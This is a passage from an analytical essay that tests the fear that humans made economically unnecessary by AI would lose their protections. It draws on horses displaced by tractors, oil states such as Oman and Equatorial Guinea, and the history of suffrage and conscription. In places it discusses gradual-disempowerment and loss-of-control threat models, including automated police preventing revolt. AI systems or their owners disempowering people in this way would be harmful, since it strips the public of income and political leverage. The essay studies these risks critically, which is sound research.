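Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on prices, which are invented here. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in an extra dollar a day. Its feed, stable and care cost 60 cents, so the farmer gains 40 cents a day by keeping it. Once many tractors compete for haulage and the price drops to 4 cents, the horse brings in only 40 cents and the farmer loses 20 cents a day, even though the horse's comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed.

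Cheaper feed can delay this. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. If feed is half of the horse's 60-cent upkeep, halving the price of feed lowers the upkeep to 45 cents, which is still too much. In a discussion under the essay, its author suggested that the decisive costs may have been those that tractors did not reduce, such as shelter, veterinary help and the farmer's time.

The same arithmetic applies to human wages. Suppose a clerk can process 40 insurance claims a day. If a machine processes each claim for $2, no employer who cares only about cost will pay her more than $80 a day. If the machine's price falls to 20 cents, the limit is $8. She and an employer might both gain from a deal at slightly less than $8, so comparative advantage still guarantees that a trade is possible. But she can't live on that wage if her food and rent cost $30 a day.

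Leontief compared wages to a horse's oats to explain why accepting lower pay would not solve the problem for long. Feeding a horse less could delay its replacement by a tractor, but a horse has to eat something, while tractors can keep improving. Workers also need some minimum to live on. In the clerk's case, the income premise is that nothing else will cover the missing $22.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that human wages will hold up better. One of his reasons is that engines were close to *perfect substitutes* for horses, so one engine replaced the same number of horses in every task. AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, which leaves people room to specialise. But he offers no measurements for engines, and the farms of 1940 suggest that tractors were imperfect substitutes for decades. The tractor in the example above is also an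 imperfect substitute, five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, yet it still replaces the horse.

Tabarrok's point about tools is better. A farm worker can drive a tractor, so the invention raises his output, but a horse gets no use from it. The difference is real, but a simple model from the discussion under the horse essay suggests that it has limits. People produce goods with the help of equipment, while other equipment produces the same goods without people, and investors put their money wherever it earns more. If capital receives the traditional third of the income in human production, the wage *w* changes in proportion to

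*A*ₕ^1.5 / *A*ᵣ^0.5,

where *A*ₕ is the productivity of people with their tools and *A*ᵣ is the productivity of fully automated production. If *A*ᵣ grows by 10 per cent a year and *A*ₕ by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year, because investors stop equipping people. To keep wages steady, *A*ₕ has to grow about a third as fast as *A*ᵣ. Tools therefore protect workers only if they improve quickly enough.

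Tabarrok also expects the owners of AI to spend much of their new wealth on things that people make. Some of this demand would probably survive, just as people still pay for horse races and pony rides, which require a horse. But in 1960, the remaining demand for horses supported only about three million of them. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less, if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises.

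### Restrepo's model of wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in the long run if machines could do every job given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power keeps growing but is never free. Assuming that machines could do every job is weaker than assuming that they do every job more cheaply than people, because some jobs may not be worth the computing power.

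Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, perhaps including crafts and live performance, which doesn't. A fixed number of people can't keep expanding bottleneck work on their own, so machines end up doing every kind of it, though people may work alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of this work for humans, because an economy that left farming entirely to people would run short of food while everything else grew.

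A worker's pay in bottleneck work then depends on how much compute she saves. If *C* is the compute needed to do the most demanding task she can perform, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute, her wage is

*w* = *A* × *C*.

If replacing an engineer for a day would take 100 units of compute, each of which could otherwise produce $3 of output, she earns $300 for the day. People who do supplementary work that machines leave to them earn less than the value of what the compute needed to replace them could otherwise produce, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

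The economy grows with its supply of compute, but *A* and *C* settle at fixed values, so wages stop growing. Labour's share of output can be no larger than human work's share of all computing resources, with human work measured by the compute needed to replace it. The highest estimate Restrepo uses for the human brain's computing power is 10¹⁸ operations a second, at which ten billion people would together supply 10²⁸. Machines might eventually supply 10⁵⁴, which would make labour's share about one part in 10²⁶. He puts today's machines at 10²¹, far below the human total even on the lowest brain estimate he uses, so on these figures labour's share would reach zero only after an enormous expansion of computing. If machines also do scientific research, wages can keep rising in his model as technology improves, but labour's share still falls to zero.

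Even when workers' share is close to zero, their total wages in this model never fall below the level before the machines came. If 1 per cent of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as such a group did before. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, the move can't increase total output, so the rest of the economy must lose at least as much as the zone produces. That loss is these workers' contribution, which is what they were being paid. Their wages must therefore have been at least as high as the old ones.

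The result is about workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. Wages can also rise and then fall. When machines can do all but one of a profession's tasks, the people who can do the remaining task may earn a large premium, which disappears when that task is automated. Restrepo cites Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which includes a scenario where wages rise and then collapse as automation becomes complete.

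Restrepo's guarantee also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone without AI needed land, they would have to compete for it with the automated economy, and their wages could fall. He thinks this danger is limited because AI would help increase the supply of land and energy.

This exception helps explain why the argument would not have saved horses. A district without engines could have kept using them, but they would have needed pasture and people to look after them, and both had other uses. Restrepo observes that even when land is scarce, the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we" own the land. That helps a person only if she owns some of the land or receives part of its income, and horses did neither.

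### Testing the comparison against the premises

Tractors displaced farm workers as well as horses. Steckel and White report that the number of people working on American farms fell from a peak of 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the country's population more than tripled to almost 310 million. Horses and mules almost disappeared from farming, but people who lost farm work could move to a city and learn another trade. This shows that the same machine can have very different effects on two groups of workers. Full automation would remove the option of learning another trade, so the farm workers' success does not show that people would be safe.

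Horses are poor evidence for the dependence premise because their owners often treated them badly even when they needed the horses' work. Being useful kept horses in existence, but it did not give them a good life, since their work included hauling coal underground and carrying soldiers into battle. Farmers likewise breed cattle in huge numbers because cattle are still useful, but they usually slaughter beef steers young.

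Horses and cattle lack economic leverage because they can't agree to stop work until conditions improve. Marshall's remark about horses comes from a passage about slaves, in which he imagines that neither punishment nor the fear of death could make them work without expensive comforts. He writes that the slaves would then either get the comforts or, if their work did not pay for the comforts, disappear. Leverage can thus improve people's treatment, but only up to the value of what they produce. Because horses never had leverage, their history can't show what happens to a group that loses it.

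The income premise was completely true of horses, which owned nothing and received only what their owners gave them. Many people own homes, shares or pension rights, though others own almost nothing.

On the safeguard premise, horses had no votes and could not go to court, yet their owners' attachment alone kept many of them alive after they stopped being useful. Amish farmers, whose religious rules restrict tractor use, still plough with horses, and a commenter under the horse essay joked that from a horse's perspective the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. These cases count against the idea that owners discard everything they no longer need. They do not show that kindness is dependable, since the share of animals sent to slaughter rose after 1940 and affection for existing horses gave nobody a reason to breed more.

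The universality premise failed for horses, because they did not die out. Unlike horses, which did not own the tractors that replaced them, some humans would presumably own the AI systems, at least at first.

The history of working horses gives no support to the loss-of-control route. Horses had never governed anything, so they had no control to lose when the engine arrived, and their history can't show whether people could regain control or how bad losing it would be.

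Someone who fears the fate of the horse can reply that property and voting rights protect people only while others respect those rights. Equitable Growth asks what would happen to people who own no property if their work were no longer worth their upkeep. A person with no assets and no vote would be in nearly the same position as the horse. The possibility of revolt would offer little reassurance if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, automated police could stop unrest early. Even a person with shares and a vote needs courts that enforce her claims and officials who accept election results. The history of horses can't show whether those institutions would survive the end of human work, because horses never had rights to lose.

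## Oil states that neglect their citizens and oil states that do not

The government of an oil state may need very little from its citizens, who, unlike horses, have rights to lose. It can pay its soldiers and officials by selling oil instead of taxing wages. If states treat people well mainly because they need their work and taxes, oil states should treat their people badly. Some do, but others have cut child deaths about as fast as any country.

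### The argument from oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have the incentives of a rentier state. They think AI resembles oil more than the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital to produce and a few firms and states will probably control it. Their title adapts *resource curse*, the term for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In *Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross traces the term to 1993 but finds the same worry in much older writers, including Adam Smith, who warned that searching for new gold and silver mines bankrupted most people who tried it.

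Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations care about ordinary people. People offer a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. The first reason is the same as the dependence premise, and the second belongs under the safeguard premise.

A government builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A software company does its employees' laundry because they could otherwise leave for a competitor. Once machines do the work, neither gets a return on this spending. Drago and Laine argue that even though parents might still prefer human teachers, nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school. Governments would live mainly on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Ordinary people would at best depend on charity, and at worst would earn less than they need to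 live and get no help.

*The Intelligence Curse* is less bleak in its next chapter, which accepts that great abundance could leave people alive and comfortable even after they lost power, but doubts that this would last. Starvation is therefore its worst case and not a firm prediction, and it gives no estimate of how likely starvation is.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how the two reasons combine. A ruler who cares only about himself pays for clinics if

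*r* + *pV* > *c*,

where *r* is the extra revenue that healthier people bring in, *p* is how much the clinics reduce his yearly chance of losing power, *V* is what keeping power is worth to him, and *c* is what the clinics cost. Suppose that they cost $100 million a year and bring in $30 million, that they make his overthrow two percentage points less likely, and that he values his position at $5 billion. They are then worth $130 million to him, and he builds them. If nobody threatens him, they are worth only $30 million, and he doesn't.

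Oil reduces *r* but does not change *p*. It also raises *V*, because a ruler with oil has more to lose. AI might reduce both *r* and *p* to nearly zero. Even then, a ruler with an income of $1 trillion could fund the clinics with 0.01 per cent of it, so he would need to care about his people only slightly to do so.

### What scholars expected of oil money

The scholars who developed the idea of the rentier state mostly expected rulers to be generous. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain that in this tradition rulers spend their *rents*, meaning income from a resource beyond what it costs to extract, on public services to keep the population quiet. In formal models, by contrast, a small elite keeps the money because it gains little from a healthy workforce and fears that educated people will organise against it. Drago and Laine take the term "rentier state" from the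 first group, but their prediction is much closer to that of the formal models.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea. Yet Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

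These figures seem to mix two measures. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday, while under-five mortality counts deaths before the fifth, so it is higher. FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, a World Bank series in a US central-bank database, gives an infant rate of 157 in 1971 and 9.5 in 2010, so the study's "child mortality" for Oman looks like the infant rate. UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea* gives an under-five rate of 109.4 for 2010, so the "infant mortality" figure for that country looks like the under-five rate. The table compares the two countries on the same measures, adding data from FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* and UNICEF's *Oman*.

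| Deaths per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Infants, 1982 | 71.5 | 129.1 |
| Infants, 2010 | 9.5 | 75.1 |
| Infants, 2023 | 8.4 | 49.1 |
| Under-fives, 1990 | 39.4 | 176.7 |
| Under-fives, 2010 | 11.7 | 109.4 |
| Under-fives, 2024 | 10.3 | 68.0 |

According to the study's figures, child mortality in Equatorial Guinea in 2010 was 12 times Oman's. The correct ratio is about eight for infants and nine for under-fives, which is still very large. The World Bank's infant series for Equatorial Guinea starts in 1982, so it can't be used to confirm the figure of 263 for 1971.

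Starting the comparison in 1971 also favours Oman, which began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea's large offshore fields opened only in the mid-1990s. Infant mortality fell by 90 per cent in Oman in the 28 years from 1967 (from 187 to 20) and by 58 per cent in Equatorial Guinea in the 28 years from 1995 (from 116 to 49). Equatorial Guinea's rate had fallen by only 10 per cent in the 13 years before 1995, so it fell faster once the oil money came. Vaccines and better treatments may have contributed more to this than Obiang did.

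Many people still die from neglect. UNICEF's latest annual figures show 3,727 deaths of children under five in Equatorial Guinea. At Oman's rate, there would have been about 560. Malaria and other local conditions explain some of the difference, but a government with this much oil money could have prevented many of these deaths.

### Why Oman changed course

In its first years of oil income, Oman spent little on its citizens. Eibl and Hertog use British diplomatic records to trace what its rulers decided and why. Sultan Said, who ruled at the time, gave 75 per cent of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought education led people to rebel, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

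An uprising began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. Many of their followers cared less about Marxism than about hunger and oppression. When a second group attacked the armed forces in mainland Oman in 1970, the Sultan's son Qaboos and his British backers deposed him.

Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 but came to only 92 per cent of revenue, because oil income was growing quickly. Qaboos also spent heavily on his army, and by 1976 it had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

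Comparing Oman before and after the coup is in some ways more informative than comparing it with Equatorial Guinea, because the country and the oil were the same. Said remained ungenerous despite having oil money and facing the threat of revolt for five years. Change required a new ruler who saw the danger differently and British advisers who agreed with him. Rulers can misjudge their own interests, so we cannot infer their behaviour from their incentives alone.

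Judging by the mortality figures, Qaboos also deserves a little less credit than the story suggests. According to FRED, infant mortality was already falling by 3.7 per cent a year in the 1960s, although figures for a country with almost no clinics are probably rough estimates. The decline sped up to 6.2 per cent a year in the 1970s and 9.6 per cent a year in the 1980s.

### Threats of revolt in other countries

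To test whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog compared countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents, and as threatened if experts rated its movements against the political system at 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4. They also separated movements seeking to take over the central government from those seeking to break away, because better clinics will not satisfy people who want their own country.

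They could not observe what a threatened country would have done without the threat, so they estimated it. They worked out the common trends in schooling and health from countries that faced no such threat. They then measured how closely each threatened country had followed those trends before the threat, and used this to project what would have happened without it. The estimated effect is the actual outcome minus the projected one. If the projected share of teenagers in secondary school is 40 per cent and the actual share is 55 per cent, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

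The table gives average effects over the following 15 years, from the results in *From Rents to Welfare*.

| Outcome | Oil-rich, rebels seek central power | Oil-poor, rebels seek central power | Oil-rich, rebels seek to secede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary enrolment (percentage points) | +15.0 | −0.5† | +0.4† |
| Primary enrolment (percentage points) | +9.7 | −5.9 | −8.9 |
| Equal access to health care (0–4 scale) | +0.25 | −0.01† | +0.06† |
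| Equal access to education (0–4 scale) | +0.22 | −0.09† | +0.36 |

† Not distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

Only oil-rich countries whose rebels wanted central power improved on all four measures. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that an oil-rich government can pay for both soldiers and teachers, while a poor one has to choose. Repression rose after threats in every group of countries, so the oil rulers who built schools also used more force.

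The samples are small. The 15-point gain in secondary enrolment comes from nine threatened countries, and the results for secession come from five at most. One of the secession results doesn't fit the theory well, because access to education improved more in oil states facing secession than in those facing a bid for central power. Revolts also don't happen at random, and bad services can cause them. Eibl and Hertog reduce this problem by matching countries on their earlier trends, and a second method gave broadly similar results.

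Two further findings make it harder to extend the result to AI. The effect held for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for the mixed group of religious and fascist ones. It also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid. Those incomes were much smaller, which makes an effect hard to detect. Still, if the pattern doesn't clearly extend from oil to other minerals, it may not extend to AI either.

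Eibl and Hertog also expect oil rulers who face no threat to steal the money and neglect the public, but their study's design can't show whether such rulers provide less than rulers without oil. The intelligence curse depends mainly on this untested half of their theory.

### Norway and democracy before oil

Norway is the standard example of an oil country that treats its people well. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil money, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. A 3 per cent return would pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year. Drago and Laine credit good government for Norway's success, and quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a watchful press when it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

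They support this with a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. By their summary, most of the countries studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. In *Natural Resources*, Van der Ploeg (2011) groups Botswana with Norway as a success and asks why other resource-rich economies did so much worse.

Norway is limited evidence about how a state would treat people it doesn't need. Drago and Laine list it among the rentier states, but by their own figures oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, against 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Their history shows that voters can keep control of a windfall while the state needs them, but not whether they could if it didn't.

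The Democratic Republic of Congo, their main example of misery amid riches, has a similar problem as evidence. They note that it has $24 trillion of untapped minerals and that 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals earn the government nothing, and mining provides only about a third of its revenue. In the passage they quote, the World Bank blames war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. Congo is better evidence of the effects of war and misrule than of how a government behaves once it no longer needs its people.

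A 2026 paper on token taxes, which are taxes on the units of text that AI systems process, wrongly says that most citizens of rentier states including Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. In Oman, about 10 in every thousand children now die before the age of five. In Saudi Arabia, the figure fell from 149 in 1973 to about 6 in 2022. Child mortality does not measure income directly, but it would be higher in both countries if most people lacked food, clean water and medicine.

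### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

People can protect themselves by voting only if they have a vote, and researchers have argued for decades about whether oil makes that less likely. The usual explanation for such an effect, which Michael Ross helped develop, is that oil money lets a ruler lower taxes and hand out favours, so fewer people demand a say in government. Experiments on taxation test part of this explanation more directly.

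In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo rejected the standard finding. They argued that earlier studies compared different countries over short periods, which could make the effects of other differences between those countries look like effects of oil. Their 2008 draft had already reported no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the weakening of democracy. For the published article, they collected data from 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with its own past. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

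Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, so more than a century of the data could not be used to measure oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized oil fields and rewrote contracts. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil helps autocrats only when they receive the money, the effect should appear after these changes.

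| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | Without oil | With oil | With much oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

In this table from Andersen and Ross, "with oil" means more than $100 of oil income per person and "with much oil" more than $500. At the later rates, a country without oil would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one transition in 22 years, and a country with oil about 29 per cent.

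They also found a flaw in Haber and Menaldo's method. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but the other countries moved further and faster, so oil may have held back democracy even in the states that made gains.

On this evidence the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. When Andersen and Ross assumed that it began after 1980, they estimated that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. When they moved the starting date to 1984, the estimated drop was 4.7 points. They estimate that oil accounts for about 3 per cent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. They also cite research suggesting that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies, which fits Norway's case.

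The discussion so far concerns who governs, but a country can lack free elections and still have good hospitals. Eibl and Hertog report that most studies of health and education find worse results in countries with more resource income. They argue that many of these studies are wrong to adjust for national income, because oil itself raises it. Suppose that oil quadruples a poor country's income and cuts infant deaths from 60 per thousand to 40, while countries that reached the same income without oil have only 10 infant deaths per thousand. Comparing countries at equal incomes would make oil appear to increase infant deaths, even though it prevented 20 per thousand. The few studies that try to avoid this mistake find that resources improve health and education on average.

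### Would AI be worse than oil?

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives a ruler a reason to prepare his people for other work, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI doesn't run out and keeps improving. An oil state also needs engineers, officials and soldiers, whereas AI and robots could replace them all. Better surveillance and armed drones could also let a government stop a revolt before it became dangerous.

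The point about depletion is weaker than it looks, because a ruler whose income will never run out has less reason to train his people but can more easily afford to support them forever. The loss of human staff is more serious, because Qaboos needed soldiers to beat the rebels, and soldiers have families who use schools and clinics.

Surveillance matters most because it would weaken the incentive that seems to have worked in Oman. Drago and Laine also doubt that the threat of revolt protects people for long, even without AI, since a ruler who buys off his people can later go back to repressing them. Oman is evidence against this, because its government has kept providing generous services even though its left-wing movements had almost vanished by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally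 around. But this explanation depends on opponents being able to rally, so it gives little reason to expect welfare to last under a government whose machines could stop any protest.

Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. Oil states are a poor test of this, because a sultan who builds schools keeps his oil. If AI companies can move abroad, or if rival states spend all their AI income on weapons, generosity could harm a government far more than it harmed Qaboos.

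AI may do less harm than oil did, because many of the countries where oil did harm were already autocracies when the money arrived. Several leading AI companies are in the United States, where people can already vote and go to court, so the country starts out closer to Norway than to Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine accept that democracy can break the resource curse, and they think autocracies with AI will probably give in to the intelligence curse. Their pessimism about democracies therefore depends on voters losing control after they stop being needed, and no oil state provides a test of that.

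### Unneeded people and their protection

Oman is strong evidence against the dependence premise as it stands. Its government has paid for schools and clinics mainly with oil money for more than fifty years, and it began doing so because it feared its people, not because it needed their work or taxes. Equatorial Guinea shows that a government with little need of its people can also leave them in misery. Both cases are consistent with a weaker premise, that when a state stops needing its people, they lose one of their protections and rely more heavily on the others.

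The evidence on the safeguard premise is mixed. Votes protected Norwegians. Omanis were protected by their government's fear of revolt, and services continued after that fear faded. Neither safeguard protected people in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's success is also incomplete, because its citizens got clinics but not the power to choose their ruler.

None of these cases comes close to extinction. Equatorial Guinea, one of the worst, has about 1.9 million people and falling child mortality. But a government that ignores a farmer usually leaves him his field, so he can feed his family without its help. If machines outbid him for the land, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, he would need someone to give him food.

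## Conscripts, taxpayers and the right to vote

Oil paid for Oman's schools, so its rulers didn't need their people's taxes. Most governments in Europe and North America had no such income. During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries they relied increasingly on ordinary people to fight in armies, work in factories and pay taxes, and over the same period those people gained schools, pensions and the vote. The dependence premise assumes that people gained these things because governments relied on them.

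David Duvenaud made this claim in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours in August 2025. He said that Western states had treated people well for 200 or 300 years "because they've needed us", particularly because freedom and private property had been the best way to achieve growth. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that once people did almost no work, a government could deny them schooling and votes without losing military strength. Duvenaud agreed, and expected countries that kept sharing power to fall behind.

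Duvenaud also thinks governments would have a new reason to take rights away. People who live on a fixed total of government payments can get more only by campaigning for a larger share at one another's expense. Today most people are too busy to block roads all day, and a state that restricted their movement would damage its own economy. He expects governments would crack down if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do. Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people would lose their political power by having too much of it, and Duvenaud accepted that description.

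The historical half of the claim draws heavily on the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers built their states largely by preparing for war. War required money and men, the people who had to supply them resisted, and rulers bargained with them. These bargains produced courts, assemblies and enforceable rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly for the view that rulers' reliance on their people made states more inclusive. He did argue that, but his work is mainly about how war increased the power of the state itself, as Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) point out in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, and a state that gets better at counting, taxing and drafting its people does not necessarily treat them better.

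The argument about AI requires more than Tilly's history, because it assumes both that people gained rights when states needed their service and taxes, and that they will lose those rights when the need ends. Rights could outlast the need that created them, just as a builder who earns a house through ten years of work keeps it when the work is finished.

### Mass armies

The need for millions of soldiers came and went with technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on army sizes in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting each year that a power was at war as one observation, for a total of 443. Before the railway, an army had to live mostly off the land it marched through, and one of several million would soon have starved. France first made serious military use of railways in 1859. From then on, the share of their populations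 that the great powers put under arms in wartime was about 2 percentage points higher. The eighteenth-century average had been 1.6 per cent. After 1970, when guided missiles let states strike from a distance, the share dropped by about 2 points.

The drop is less certain than the rise because few great-power wars took place after 1970. The researchers found no similar jump after 1789, although historians often date the mass army to the French Revolution.

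Needing soldiers is not enough to produce political rights, as Russia and China show. Russia conscripted men regularly from 1705 and made service universal in 1874, but for nearly all of that time it held no free national elections. The People's Republic of China introduced conscription in the 1950s and has never held a free national election. Across the whole sample, democratic great powers mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than the others, but this could be because voters fight more willingly or because governments short of soldiers grant the vote.

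Ticchi and Vindigni built a mathematical model to explain why the same need might bring votes in one country and not in another. An army can conscript a man, but his officers can't easily tell how hard he fights. Rulers who want him to fight hard have to offer him something, most obviously money. But he knows they will be tempted to stop paying once peace looks secure.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, payments to soldiers' families cost the rulers 10 a year, and giving everyone the vote costs them 20, because poor voters will choose higher taxes. The chance of another war is 10 per cent a year just after a war and 2 per cent after a long peace. If the rulers cheat the soldiers, the soldiers won't fight next time and the country will lose.

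| Cost of a defeat to the rulers | Expected yearly loss from cheating, just after a war | The same, after a long peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1 | The rulers offer nothing, because even the payments cost more than the risk. |
| 300 | 30 | 6 | Soldiers don't trust a promise of payments, so the rulers grant the vote. |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | The rulers keep up the payments even in peacetime, so they need not grant the vote. |

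In the middle row, soldiers value the vote because they keep it after the danger has passed. If rulers could cancel it in peacetime, it would be worth no more than their promise of money. So a theory in which rulers grant rights because they need people can also imply that those rights remain when the need ends. Ticchi and Vindigni get this result by assuming that rulers who have granted the vote can never take it back. Their model therefore can't show whether rulers with automated armies could do so, which is the question at issue in the argument about AI.

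They give Prussia as an example of the bottom row. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, Prussia abolished serfdom and introduced universal military service, and in the 1880s Bismarck gave Germans insurance against sickness, accidents and old age. Yet Prussia's voting system still favoured the rich until the end of the First World War. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute this to Prussia's exposed borders, which made defeat so dangerous that soldiers could trust the government's promises. Britain was better protected by the sea, and in 1918 Parliament extended the vote, increasing the electorate from 8 million to 21 million.

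This is a plausible reading of a few cases, but it doesn't test the argument, because Ticchi and Vindigni judge how dangerous defeat was after they already know what each country did. They concede that no major war prompted Britain to extend the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Their list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the First World War also includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which all stayed neutral. These four countries kept armies ready, but their governments had no soldiers to repay for fighting.

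### Fear of revolution and better government

Denmark and Norway adopted universal suffrage in 1915, before the revolutions in Russia and Germany. Sweden and the Netherlands did so in 1918 and 1919, when their governments had reason to fear that those revolutions would spread. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether such fear led European governments to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. They could not measure how threatened a government felt, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries, giving more weight to nearby ones in some tests.

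One more revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. Such an increase in the odds would raise a 5 per cent chance of reform in a given year to about 8.4 per cent. The effect was stronger close to the revolution and weaker in very unequal countries, where the rich had more to lose from poor voters. Leaving out the years after 1913 made almost no difference, so the upheaval around the First World War does not explain the result.

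Liberal ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms, but the effect of revolutions remained when Aidt and Jensen controlled for the number of prominent liberal writers from each country. They calculate that, to explain the effect away, any factor they had missed would need to be at least 2.5 times as strong as everything they measured. They also found some evidence that war led to reform. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Workers of the world, unite!*, reports little support for modernisation theory, which says that countries become democratic as they grow richer and better educated. This counts somewhat against Duvenaud's emphasis on growth, though modernisation theory is about national income rather than which workers a state needs.

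The political scientist Adam Przeworski reached a similar conclusion about revolution in *Conquered or Granted?*, using worldwide data. Poorer men gained the vote mainly when elites feared revolution. Women usually gained it later, when parties calculated that female voters would help them win. Ticchi and Vindigni instead explain women's suffrage as a reward for war work, and President Wilson argued for it in 1918 as a war measure. Each explanation could be true of different countries.

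Fear of revolution belongs under the safeguard premise. People can revolt whether or not anyone would employ them. If fear of revolution was the main reason they won the vote, they could lose their jobs and still have their main source of leverage, as long as revolt remained possible. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police to make revolt impossible, but that is a separate step that the loss of work does not cause.

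Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that elites could gain from extending the vote even when nobody threatened them. Politicians can win over a small electorate with private favours, but as more people vote, favours become too expensive and politicians compete by offering things that benefit everyone.

An example, again with invented numbers, is a town with 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. A politician can promise about £20 each to 51 voters, who will prefer that to a clean water supply worth £15 to every resident. But the 100 voters get only £10 each on average, and none of them knows whether he will be among the 51. If 2,000 people can vote, the same money provides only about £1 for each member of a majority, so they prefer the water supply. The original voters are then £5 better off on average, which gives them a reason to extend the vote.

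Lizzeri and Persico find this consistent with how public spending and party competition changed in nineteenth-century Britain. Their account could apply to people without jobs, because each additional voter, employed or not, makes it more expensive to win elections with favours. It applies less well if a few people own the machines and have no use for the public services that other voters want.

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* explains British reform in a way that is closer to the dependence premise. Its explanation belongs to a family of theories in which elites share power because they need others to help pay for a valuable public project. If income from machines paid for everything, elites would no longer have this motive.

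### Schools that taught obedience

The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), that elites who needed mass armies provided more public services and took less for themselves, but also tried to make their populations more alike. A village school could serve both aims by teaching boys to read and to love the nation that might send them to war.

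Kulveit and colleagues describe universal public education as one of the "necessary responses to the state's dependence on its citizenry", citing a 2022 work by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. Her article of that year, *Education or Indoctrination?*, gives a darker explanation. She found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After the civil war of 1859, Chile's government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. She argues that it did so to teach children obedience and respect for authority, not as a concession to their parents.

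Her findings fit the sentence in *Gradual Disempowerment* only if "dependence" includes depending on people not to revolt. They do not show that governments built schools because they wanted skilled workers. They also make schooling a doubtful sign that a government treats its people well. A ruler with automated police might close schools built to teach obedience because he no longer needed them, and the children would no longer be indoctrinated or taught to read.

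### What taxation does to citizens

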